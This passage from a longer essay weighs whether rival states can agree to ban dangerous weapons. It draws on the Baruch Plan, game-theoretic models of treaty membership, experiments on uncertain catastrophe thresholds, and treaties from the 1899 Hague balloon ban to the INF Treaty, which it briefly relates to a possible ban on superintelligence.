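A government may refuse a treaty that would make it safer because the treaty would help its rival more. Suppose one country has 1,500 warheads and another has 1,000, and each scraps 500. The larger arsenal goes from 1.5 times the size of the smaller one to twice its size. Cutting both arsenals by a third would keep the ratio the same, but the country that is behind may want to catch up before it accepts any limit. Vaynman and Volpe think China takes this position towards the United States today.

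Governments that seek an advantage over a rival can sometimes still reach a treaty with it. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) finds that governments have usually sought several things from arms control at once, including stability and an edge over the other side, as the Nixon administration did when it negotiated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Two rivals that fear different weapons can each give up the one the other fears most. Coe and Vaynman add that even a government determined to stay ahead should prefer to do so cheaply, so a wish for superiority does not by itself explain why it rejects a deal.

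Governments also have to get treaties past opponents at home. In 1999 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which needed a two-thirds majority in favour. The treaty cannot enter into force without the United States. Dodge points out that successive US governments have nevertheless complied with its terms ever since.

Coe and Vaynman treat domestic opposition mostly as a result of the inspection problem, because hawks would have less to object to if rivals accepted thorough inspections. The test ban does not fully fit this explanation. Some senators opposed it because the United States might need to test its own ageing warheads, and better access to Russian test sites would not have addressed that concern. Industry can also object to the inspections themselves. Vaynman and Volpe report that, before states adopted the Chemical Weapons Convention in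 1993, chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The United States once offered to give up nuclear weapons while it was the only country that had them. The idea of international control predated the bomb's first use. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr took his fears of an arms race to Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). That September two of Roosevelt's science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that the American and British lead would last only three or four years (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*). In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly set it up the next month.

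The State Department formed a committee under its second-ranking official, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American position. The committee consulted a board led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer was the board's physicist. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 rejected a ban that relied on "inspection and similar police-like methods", because inspectors would have had to work out the purpose of every national uranium plant, and any peaceful plant could later be switched to making bombs.

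The consultants proposed that no country should own such plants. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, an Atomic Development Authority would hold a world monopoly over the dangerous stages of the work. It would own or control the materials and facilities needed for weapons, and it would develop atomic energy for peaceful use. A country that ran such a plant itself would be in violation, whatever the plant was for. The consultants also wanted the authority to do research, because they thought an authority that only policed others would fall behind and fail to recognise new threats. Its plants would be spread across several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would be warned and would still have plants on theirs.

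Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by Truman, presented the plan to the commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the international authority but added swift punishment for violators, and he insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto its own punishment. The original proposals had relied more on openness and early warning than on penalties, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Under Baruch's version, the United States would keep its bombs until the new system was working.

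Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a different plan. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, then destroy all their stocks within three months after it took effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws. The commission would work out international controls afterwards, and the veto would remain.

Each country's plan put the risk on the other. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories while the United States still had the bomb, and American bombers could have used a survey of those sites as a target list. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts deadlock here because the inspections Washington needed to trust Moscow would have endangered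 the Soviet Union.

On 30 December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based on the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and the plan went no further. As with the 2017 treaty, a large majority could not replace the consent of the government whose weapons were at issue.

### Whether agreement was ever possible

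Historians and political scientists disagree about how close the two sides came to an agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), which also published Dodge and Trachtenberg, sees every sign that the Americans meant their original proposal seriously. But a sincere offer may still be one the other side will never accept. Zaidi and Dafoe judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning several causes would each have been enough. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world and had grown more distrustful of each other since early 1945. By mid-1946, when Baruch gave his speech, the American administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control.

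Zaidi and Dafoe are cautious about how much to conclude from one case. They write that a single large shock to the decision-making might have changed the outcome, and that historians know much less about Soviet deliberations than about American ones. They also stress that such a radical proposal became official American policy at all. An analyst who judged political feasibility by what governments had accepted before 1945 would not have expected the United States to adopt it.

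The political scientist Nathan Sears studied atomic control, the ban on biological weapons and AI to understand why great powers so often fail to take extraordinary action against threats to all of humanity. In his account, leaders can treat a technology mainly as a danger to everyone or mainly as a danger in a rival's hands. When the second view prevails, each government puts getting ahead of its rival before their common survival. Which view prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, which groups have influence at home, and what leaders believe. On this account, an agreement in 1946 was possible in principle, but leaders on both sides would have needed different beliefs.

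*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears but is more pessimistic about the chances of agreement in 1946. According to the author's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control, while Stalin seems never to have considered it. If that is right, Baruch's changes probably made little difference. Nobody can be sure, because the United States never formally offered Moscow the unamended Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

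The article also suggests why the chance did not return. In 1946 people still disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity's survival. By the time the danger was widely recognised, governments had built their defences around the bomb and it had become hard to give up. Many people also believe nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent. Each generation enjoys that benefit and leaves most of the risk to later ones, so a selfish government can find it sensible to keep the weapons even if they will almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually.

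The political scientist Florian Rabitz finds a similar problem in international regulation of technology generally. While a technology is new, uncertainty about it and differences in what states can do with it prevent strong agreements. Those obstacles shrink with time, but by then societies depend on the technology. In early 1946 only one government had atomic bombs to give up. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949, and by the end of 1964 Britain, France and China had tested theirs.

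## Why agreements that are easy to reach often change little

Governments comply with most of the treaties they join, even though few treaties include penalties for breaking them. In the early 1990s the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes and several political scientists argued from this record that states seldom break agreements on purpose. They attributed most failures to vague wording, shortages of money or trained staff, and economic shocks, and concluded that technical help does more good than sanctions. If they were right, supporters of a ban could accept weak enforcement and still expect results.

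In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom suspect that states comply with treaties because they mostly sign ones that require little. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75%. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds equally few in both, and concludes that rehearsals waste money. She overlooks the possibility that her own orchestras switched to easier music.

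A treaty's depth is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from conditions when the treaty was signed or from the trend up to that point.

By this measure, several famous arms agreements were shallow. The 1972 interim agreement on long-range missiles froze American and Soviet land-based launchers at the number each side already had or was building. The United States was building none, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. SALT II, signed in 1979, required cuts in launchers, but Downs and colleagues calculate that it allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%.

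They also argue that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Suppose two countries charge each other tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. As the agreed cut gets deeper, each country's gain from keeping its own tariff high grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. In their example, the threat of a trade war lasting two periods is enough to enforce a cut of 5%, but even the threat of a permanent trade war cannot enforce a cut of more than about 37%.

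World trade rules developed roughly as this example suggests. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, an accused country could veto a ruling against itself, and members used sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, whose rules made retaliation automatic unless every member objected.

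The arms treaties signed at the end of the Cold War are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. START, for example, cut the warheads it covered by about 40% but had no provision for punishing violators. They concede that deep agreements without enforcement exist, but doubt that the arms treaties were as deep as they look, because the Soviet political system was collapsing and might have given up many weapons anyway. A sceptic could explain away almost any deep treaty this way, and Gray's paradox has the same problem. Their main point still holds, though, so a long list of well-kept treaties cannot rebut the feasibility objection unless some of those treaties also changed what governments did.

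### How many states will join

Other treaties accomplish little because too few states join. No world authority can compel a state to join, so a lasting agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The economist Scott Barrett developed this idea for pollution treaties and concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that such treaties can do little when many countries share a problem. He reached a similar result with simple algebra in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998).

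Imagine N identical states, each deciding whether to restrain itself, perhaps by not building some weapon. Restraint costs a state c and gives every state, itself included, a benefit b, where

b < c < Nb

Because b < c < Nb, no state gains by restraining itself alone, but every state would be better off if they all did.

Now let k states sign a treaty and decide together what to do. If they all restrain themselves, each gets kb − c. If none does, each gets nothing. They will go ahead only if kb is at least c, so the treaty needs at least c/b members. Its stable membership, k*, is the smallest whole number at or above c/b:

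k* = ⌈c/b⌉

This assumes that members go ahead when restraint would leave them exactly as well off as before. *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty* (Burger and Kolstad, 2009) makes the same assumption.

If a treaty has k* members and one leaves, restraint is no longer worthwhile for the others. They stop, so the state that left loses the benefits of the treaty. If the treaty has more than k* members, the others continue their restraint when one leaves, so that state avoids c and loses only b. Extra members therefore leave, and outsiders stay out because they would bear c and gain only b by joining.

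Suppose there are 100 states and restraint costs each of them 10. The outcome depends on how much good each state's restraint does:

| | b = 4 | b = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| c/b | 2.5 | 90.9 |
| States that join | 3 | 91 |
| Gain to each member | 2 | 0.01 |
| Gain to each outsider | 12 | 10.01 |
| Total gain from the treaty | 1,170 | 91 |
| Total gain if all 100 restrained themselves | 39,000 | 100 |

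When b is 4, the treaty secures 3% of the possible gain. When b is 0.11, it secures 91%, but there is little to gain, and nine states outside the treaty receive almost all of it. More states join when b is small because restraint is then worthwhile only if many take part, which makes each member of a large group indispensable. But a small b also means that their restraint does little good.

Barrett argues that a treaty that takes effect only if all 100 states join would not stop states from holding out, because the others could not credibly threaten to abandon it over a single holdout. Suppose b is 4 and 99 states are ready. If they give up because of the last one, they get nothing, but if they rewrite the treaty and go ahead without it, each gets 386, so they would go ahead. Every state can foresee this and hope to be the holdout. A threat to resume arming permanently after one violation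 is similarly unconvincing, because the states that carried it out would soon prefer to negotiate a new deal.

Cooperation is poor in this version of the model even though it assumes that every state keeps the treaties it joins. Barrett therefore thinks free-riding may be a bigger obstacle than the weak enforcement that worried Downs and colleagues. A member that cheats harms the others no more than one that leaves, so a treaty that gives states good reason to stay also gives them good reason to comply. This holds only if the other members can detect cheating, and Coe and Vaynman's work on inspections suggests that they often can't when the treaty covers weapons.

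In the model, agreement is easier when fewer states are involved, and only a few states can build some weapons. With only two states, c is less than 2b, so c/b is between one and two and both states join. A ban on a technology that only two governments could develop might still fail over inspections, but not because other countries were free-riding. But a state that stays out of a disarmament treaty may be able to threaten the members, whereas one that stays out of a pollution treaty only gets cleaner air. The model leaves out this extra reason to stay armed, so it may overestimate how many states would join a weapons ban.

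### Payments and penalties

The model also assumes that nobody pays states to join or punishes those that stay out, and that each act of restraint costs the same and does the same amount of good. Changing only the assumption about costs does not improve the outcome much. In an example published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, each further cut in pollution costs a country more than the last. Of the ten countries that share the problem, at most three sign a stable treaty. The treaty raises the ten countries' combined benefits from 38,000 to 57,200, while full cooperation would raise them to 200,000.

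Payments look more promising, but they enlarge the treaty only if the states that pay can commit themselves to staying. In the case with three members and b equal to 4, a fourth state that joined would reduce its own gain from 12 to 6 and raise each original member's gain by 4. The three could each pay the newcomer 2 to make up its loss and still be better off by 2. But each of them would then have a gain of 4 as a member, and could have 12 by leaving if the other three kept to the treaty.

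In theory, a large enough penalty for staying out would bring in all 100 states. Joining leaves a state worse off by c − b, which is 6 in this example, so the penalty would have to be more than 6. But some government has to impose it, and punishing others usually hurts the punisher too. Trade restrictions can do little enough harm to the states imposing them that the threat is believable, and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, used them against outsiders.

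Trade measures do not guarantee a treaty's success. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to another form of cooperation at best creates a coordination problem, in which the treaty can still fail because countries expect it to. A government that considers a weapon essential to its survival may also accept heavy trade losses, as North Korea has.

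Other economists have built models in which large agreements last even when the gains are large. In some of these models, states have a reason to stay because leaving would set off a long and damaging delay before the others could agree on a new treaty.

Experiments with people playing for money only partly support the theory. In Burger and Kolstad's experiment, players could join a coalition that decided by majority vote whether its members would contribute to a public good. The model predicts smaller coalitions when contributions are more valuable, but in the experiment more valuable contributions led to larger ones. This is evidence against the most discouraging part of Barrett's result, though the players, unlike governments, did not have to answer to an army or a legislature.

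In a 2025 experiment, Detemple and Kosfeld asked players whether they would bind themselves to contribute (*The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*). The commitment took effect only if all the willing players then voted for it. Groups of eight or twelve almost never managed this, unlike groups of four. Most players would go ahead even if a few others refused to commit, but a minority objected to letting anyone free-ride, and larger groups were more likely to include an objector. If each voter has a 10% chance of objecting, three voters will agree unanimously 73% of the time, and eleven only 31%. The CCW also requires consensus, and it has more than 100 members.

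### When nobody knows where catastrophe begins

In Barrett's model, damage changes smoothly, so each state's restraint helps a little whatever the others do. Some dangers may instead have a threshold beyond which disaster follows. A known threshold can make cooperation easier, because each state's contribution may be the one that prevents the disaster.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students, in 40 groups of ten, at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid all ten players €0.05. If the group bought too few, each player lost a large sum. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding. Nobody told them that the game had anything to do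 with climate change.

Ten groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips and that falling short would cost each player €15. Another ten knew the threshold but were told only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. Ten more knew that the loss was €15, but a spinning wheel would set the threshold between 100 and 200 chips after they had bought their chips. The last ten groups knew neither number.

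| What the players did not know | Average number of chips bought | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation held up when players did not know how bad the catastrophe would be, but collapsed when they did not know how many chips would prevent it. If a group is on course to buy exactly 150 chips and knows that it needs them all, a player who buys one fewer saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the group has already passed 100, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that each chip pays every player, but the chip costs €1. It is worth €2 to the ten players together, but each of them does better if someone else buys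 it.

Players who did not know the threshold proposed an average target of 166 chips, against 152 in the groups that knew everything, and pledged slightly more each. But 82% of them then bought fewer chips than they had pledged. A group could propose high targets, make generous pledges and still fail to avert disaster.

Even a little uncertainty about the threshold made most groups fail. In a follow-up experiment, described in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range in which the threshold could lie. Every group failed when the range was 140 to 160 chips, and four in ten succeeded when it was 145 to 155, according to Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

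Hurlstone and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which groups of six made contributions over ten rounds. At first, the threshold for avoiding catastrophe could lie anywhere from $0 to $240. In the sixth round, some groups learned that it lay between $108 and $132, and their contributions rose. These groups became less likely to suffer the catastrophe but still could not reliably avoid it. A vaguer warning, with a range of $84 to $156, did not have this effect.

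Students playing for a few euros are a poor substitute for governments, and none of them was trying to dominate the others. If the result does apply to governments, it makes a ban on superintelligence less likely to work, because researchers disagree about how capable an AI system would have to be to endanger humanity. A treaty could set a precise limit, but fear of catastrophe would help to hold states to it only if they believed that catastrophe began at that limit.

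### The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons

Governments can easily agree to give up a weapon that does not work yet. In 1899, the first Hague peace conference banned three new weapons: poison gas, expanding bullets and explosives dropped from balloons (Trager 2022, *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*). The balloon ban was to last only five years. Crews could not steer balloons well enough to hit much, so the signatories gave up almost nothing. The American delegate William Crozier had argued for the time limit, saying that later aircraft might be accurate enough to make war shorter and less destructive.

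A second conference renewed the ban in 1907, but by then pilots could steer airships and aeroplanes, and Germany, France, Russia and Italy did not sign. An Italian pilot dropped small bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911. During the First World War both sides bombed cities from the air.

The 1899 ban seems to have required almost nothing of governments that they would not have done anyway. They accepted it while the weapon was useless, and several of the most important ones let it lapse once the weapon became useful. Governments deliberately chose a temporary ban, so this does not show that a permanent one would also have failed. Their choice does suggest that early agreement is easier partly because governments expect to be able to change their minds.

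### The Kellogg-Briand Pact

In August 1928 fifteen governments signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact in Paris, renouncing war as an instrument of national policy. Most of the world's states eventually joined. The Pact provided for no sanctions, and governments kept the right to defend themselves and to judge when they were doing so.

The Kellogg-Briand Pact almost completely failed to prevent war in the decade that followed. Japan, Italy and Germany were among the original signatories, yet Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, and Germany invaded Poland in 1939.

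The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro defend the Kellogg-Briand Pact in *The Internationalists* (2017). They argue that before 1928 a state could lawfully keep territory it took in a war, and that the Pact began to end that right. In January 1932 the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, announced that the United States would not recognise gains made by violating the Pact, and the League of Nations soon took a similar position. After the Second World War the Nuremberg tribunal relied on the Pact when it convicted German leaders of waging aggressive war. Conquest has been much rarer since then.

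The change in the law is well documented, but its effect on conquest is harder to establish. Nuclear weapons, American alliances and the UN Charter could each account for much of the decline. Allied armies, not the Pact, drove Japan out of Manchuria, and the Soviet Union kept the Baltic states for half a century although many governments never recognised the annexation. Even so, the Pact is a difficult case for the claim that feasible measures are ineffective. A critic in 1939 would have had good reason to call it worthless, but might have underestimated how later governments could use the rule it established.

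### The Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. Trager thinks states accepted it more easily because some powerful countries considered these weapons less effective than others they had, so catching cheats mattered less. President Richard Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, so the treaty required the United States to change little.

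The Biological Weapons Convention required a great deal of the Soviet Union, which signed it and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s Soviet officials built up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that was disguised as a civilian drug industry and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the Convention gave them no right to inspect the plant. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

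A ban without inspections can make cheating more attractive, because a state that cheats may expect to be the only one with the weapon. But there is little sign that Soviet leaders reasoned this way, and some scientists who worked on the Soviet biological weapons programme said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that belief. Governments spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose defence and commercial secrets and still fail to catch violators.

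Trager nonetheless argues that the Convention has probably made biological weapons much less important in world affairs. Syria is the only state that has recently claimed to have any, and scientists cannot admit to working on them. A government that must hide its programme finds it harder to recruit staff, train troops or threaten enemies with the weapon. Trager accepts that nobody can know what would have happened without the treaty, but expects that leaders who wanted to terrorise their rivals or their own people would have used such weapons more.

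Trager's own account of why the treaty was easy to reach weakens this argument. If powerful states thought biological weapons were of little use, many of them would have done without them anyway, so their restraint is poor evidence that the treaty worked. The rarity of open programmes is also weak evidence that secret ones were rare. The treaty probably had the most effect on governments that were mildly interested in biological weapons and cared about their reputation, and the least on the Soviet Union, which had the largest programme.

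## Strict agreements that rival states accepted

The balloon ban and the Kellogg-Briand Pact required little of their signatories, so they are poor evidence on whether rivals will ever accept burdensome limits. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 are better evidence, because all three made governments destroy large numbers of weapons they had already paid for. If any one of them was both strict and effective, the feasibility objection's general claim is false.

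### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were planning larger fleets of capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that navies then considered decisive. According to the US Navy historians Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, President Woodrow Wilson's 1919 programme would have added more than 50 first-line vessels and put the US Navy ahead of Britain's. His successor, Warren Harding, called a conference instead. In November 1921 Harding's secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the delegates by proposing to scrap 66 American, British and Japanese ships, some of them unfinished or only planned.

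Much of Hughes's proposal survived into the treaty that five powers signed the following February. These are the main limits in its text, from the Foreign Relations of the United States volume *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922):

| | Capital ships kept at first | Later limit on capital ships (tons) | Limit on aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
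| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The three largest navies had to dispose of all their other capital ships, including those still under construction. They had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make the ships unfit to fight, and 18 months to sink them, break them up or turn them into targets. The United States abandoned six battleships and four battlecruisers it had begun building, and in 1924 it sank another battleship, the three-quarters-finished *Washington*, as a target. With a few exceptions, no country could start a new capital ship for ten years. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the pause to the end of 1936 (text in NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

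They accepted mainly to save money. Somogyi and Blanton note that France and Italy had war damage to repair, and that American voters, in a deep recession, wanted to spend less on arms. Japan resented its smaller share. It had asked for 70% of the American tonnage but settled for 60%, after American codebreakers read its delegates' instructions and learned that it would accept that figure. But the head of the Japanese delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that a treaty would also shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Japan also gained a promise from the United States and Britain not to strengthen their bases across much of the western Pacific.

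The treaty stopped the race in battleships, but some of the competition shifted to other types of warship. It limited these to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not cap their number, so navies built cruisers up to the maximum size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to close this gap. France and Italy stayed away, and the others could not agree on how to divide the tonnage. The London treaty restricted cruisers and destroyers in 1930. Navies also had plenty of unused carrier tonnage, so they converted some half-built capital ships that they would otherwise have had to scrap, including the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and the Japanese *Akagi* and *Kaga*.

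Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the treaty's limits lapsed two years later. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. The treaty had limited battleships to 35,000 tons.

The former Pentagon official Eric Edelman is sceptical of this record. In a 2021 brief for CSBA, a defence think tank in Washington, he endorses the historian Robert Kaufman's conclusion that "arms limitation will fail without corresponding political détente". The evidence supports much of this. The powers had been allies in the war, and at the same conference they signed a treaty meant to keep China from becoming a cause of conflict among them. The naval limits collapsed after Japan seized Manchuria and Japanese politics changed. But American and Japanese officers kept planning for war against each other throughout the 1920s,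 so the two countries accepted the limits while they were still rivals.

The five signatories still valued the battleships they gave up, although sceptics also argue that battleships were already obsolete. American bombers had sunk a captured German battleship in a test in 1921, and carriers later decided the Pacific war. But most admirals were not convinced that battleships were obsolete, and all five signatories started new ones in the 1930s.

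Cheating did occur. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog by a naval enthusiast, accuses Japan of cheating extensively but still credits the treaty with halting the race and cutting spending. That seems right, since an extra thousand tons or two on a cruiser matters much less than cancelling a 40,000-ton battleship. A better reason to doubt the treaty's effect is that Congress might have cancelled some of Wilson's ships anyway. Edelman points out in a CSBA brief that the United States did not build up to the levels the treaty allowed.

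### The zero option and the INF Treaty

In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could hit most of NATO's European members but not the United States. Some European governments feared that the United States would not risk its own cities to defend theirs. In December 1979 NATO decided that the United States would station 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Europe from 1983, and would meanwhile negotiate limits with the Soviet Union. Few people expected the Soviet Union to give up the SS-20 altogether, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

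In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which Moscow would dismantle missiles it had already deployed and Washington would cancel missiles it had not yet deployed. His secretary of state, Alexander Haig, had objected that the idea was "not negotiable", according to History News Network. In ADST's oral history *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), a diplomat recalled that people thought the proposal "impossible and ridiculous" and suspected an attempt to sabotage the talks. The Kremlin called it a "propaganda ploy", according to Fischer's *Nuclear Abolitionism, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the 1987 Intermediate Nuclear Forces*.

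Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who drafted the proposal, defended it as serious in the WGBH interview *Arms Control Negotiations*. Pentagon studies had found that just over 50 SS-20s could destroy almost every important military target in western Europe, so a lower limit would not have made NATO much safer. Perle also thought a complete ban would be easier to verify.

Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983 as the American missiles began to arrive. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, and by July 1987 he had accepted the zero option and extended it to shorter-range missiles. He and Reagan signed the treaty that December. It banned all of the two countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, nuclear or conventional, but allowed missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft.

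In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton use memoirs and declassified records to explain why Moscow accepted what they call a "hugely unequal agreement". Soviet planners had privately concluded in the 1970s that nobody could win a nuclear war in Europe. Their doctrine called for armies to advance 150 kilometres a day, but their studies found that even 50 would be impossible on a radioactive battlefield, and that most of the soldiers would die. Gorbachev also wanted to relieve the economy of the arms race. And he feared the Pershing II, which he called "a gun pressed to our temple" and which Soviet leaders thought could kill them before they could respond.

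The remaining obstacle was Gorbachev's insistence on settling the missiles together with long-range weapons and Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space. Soviet scientists persuaded him that the shield was unlikely to work. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev then argued that he had to sign a separate missile treaty soon if he wanted a larger one before Reagan left office. The Politburo agreed in February 1987.

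Proposals that their drafters expected the other side to refuse helped produce the treaty. In 1985 the Soviet General Staff secretly wrote a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. By one account, its drafters thought the Americans would almost certainly reject it and valued it as propaganda. Gorbachev took the plan seriously and, since his generals had written it, used it to press them into supporting deep cuts. Reagan, who also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, had taken up a zero option that most of his diplomats thought hopeless.

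Gorbachev still had to overrule the armed forces. American negotiators demanded that the treaty cover the Oka, a new missile that should have been exempt because Soviet engineers had tested it to only 400 kilometres. Gorbachev agreed at a meeting with the American secretary of state in April 1987, and kept the chief of the General Staff out of the room until they had finished discussing it. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". A few weeks later a West German amateur pilot flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square, which gave Gorbachev an excuse to replace Sokolov.

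#### What the treaty destroyed

Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846 (National Security Archive, *INF Treaty, 1987-2019*, 2019). The Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991 (Harahan, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, 2019). The missiles were especially dangerous because they could reach their targets within minutes, leaving leaders little time to check whether a warning was real.

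Inspectors first confirmed how many missiles each side had, then watched their destruction and checked that bases had closed. They also kept a permanent watch on the gates of former missile factories, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. The Soviet Union had resisted inspections on its territory for decades, but in 1987 it offered more access than the United States would grant in return.

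Coe and Vaynman expect a total ban on nuclear weapons to need more intrusive monitoring than a limit, while Perle thought the zero option would need less. Both can be right, because each superpower kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden SS-20s would not have given Moscow a decisive advantage. A complete ban on the missiles also meant that inspectors did not have to count them, since any missile found after the deadline was a violation.

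#### How the treaty ended

The inspections ended on schedule in May 2001, as the U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) announced. American intelligence believed that by about the mid-2000s Russia had begun secretly developing a land-based cruise missile, the 9M729, that could fly farther than the treaty allowed. The treaty let a country test a missile to distances beyond 500 kilometres if it was meant for ships or aircraft and was fired from a fixed launcher. American officials said that Russia tested the 9M729 this way, then tested it at shorter distances from a mobile launcher, and so developed a banned weapon without openly testing one.

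The United States first made the accusation publicly in 2014. Russia replied that the missile could not fly as far as 500 kilometres, and that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The treaty's dispute commission met in 2016 and 2017 but settled nothing, according to the Congressional Research Service. In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile. American officials answered that looking at it would not show how far it could fly, and demanded its destruction. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

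Russia was probably motivated partly by the missiles of countries outside the treaty. Its defence minister complained to American officials in 2005 and 2007 that China, Iran and Pakistan could build missiles that the treaty denied Russia, according to Edelman's CSBA brief. Russia and the United States tried to persuade other countries to accept the same ban, but none would. President Donald Trump also cited China's missiles when he announced the American withdrawal. A treaty between two countries had been easier to negotiate than one among many, but it became less attractive to both as others armed.

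For about 20 years, the INF Treaty was a strict measure that rivals had accepted and that removed the weapons it covered. Sceptics reply that relations had already improved. Trachtenberg quotes Reagan's remark that "we're armed because we mistrust each other", and Edelman argues that changes inside the Soviet Union had largely settled the dispute over Europe. Gorbachev's rise clearly mattered, but when the Politburo made its decision in February 1987, Soviet troops were still stationed across eastern Europe and fighting American-armed guerrillas in Afghanistan. Savranskaya and Blanton also trace some of the new trust to the Reagan-Gorbachev summits, where arms control was the main business, so the talks partly produced the better relations that sceptics use to explain them.

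The claim that the missiles had lost their military value is stronger for some than for others. Perle said the American missiles were not much of a loss because they were too vulnerable to attack. Soviet planners had come to doubt that nuclear weapons would help them in Europe, but nobody in the Soviet armed forces thought the Oka missile had lost its military value.

Russian cheating ended the treaty but did not bring back the 2,692 missiles. In 2017 Jim Mattis, about to become Trump's defence secretary, said the violation gave Russia no "significant military advantage". The loss of the ban may matter more than the original breach. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

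Perle later said that the people who had thought the Soviets would never agree were "obviously wrong", though he conceded that they could say they had not counted on Gorbachev. That is a fair defence of their 1981 forecast, but not of saying "never", since the Soviets agreed within six years.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

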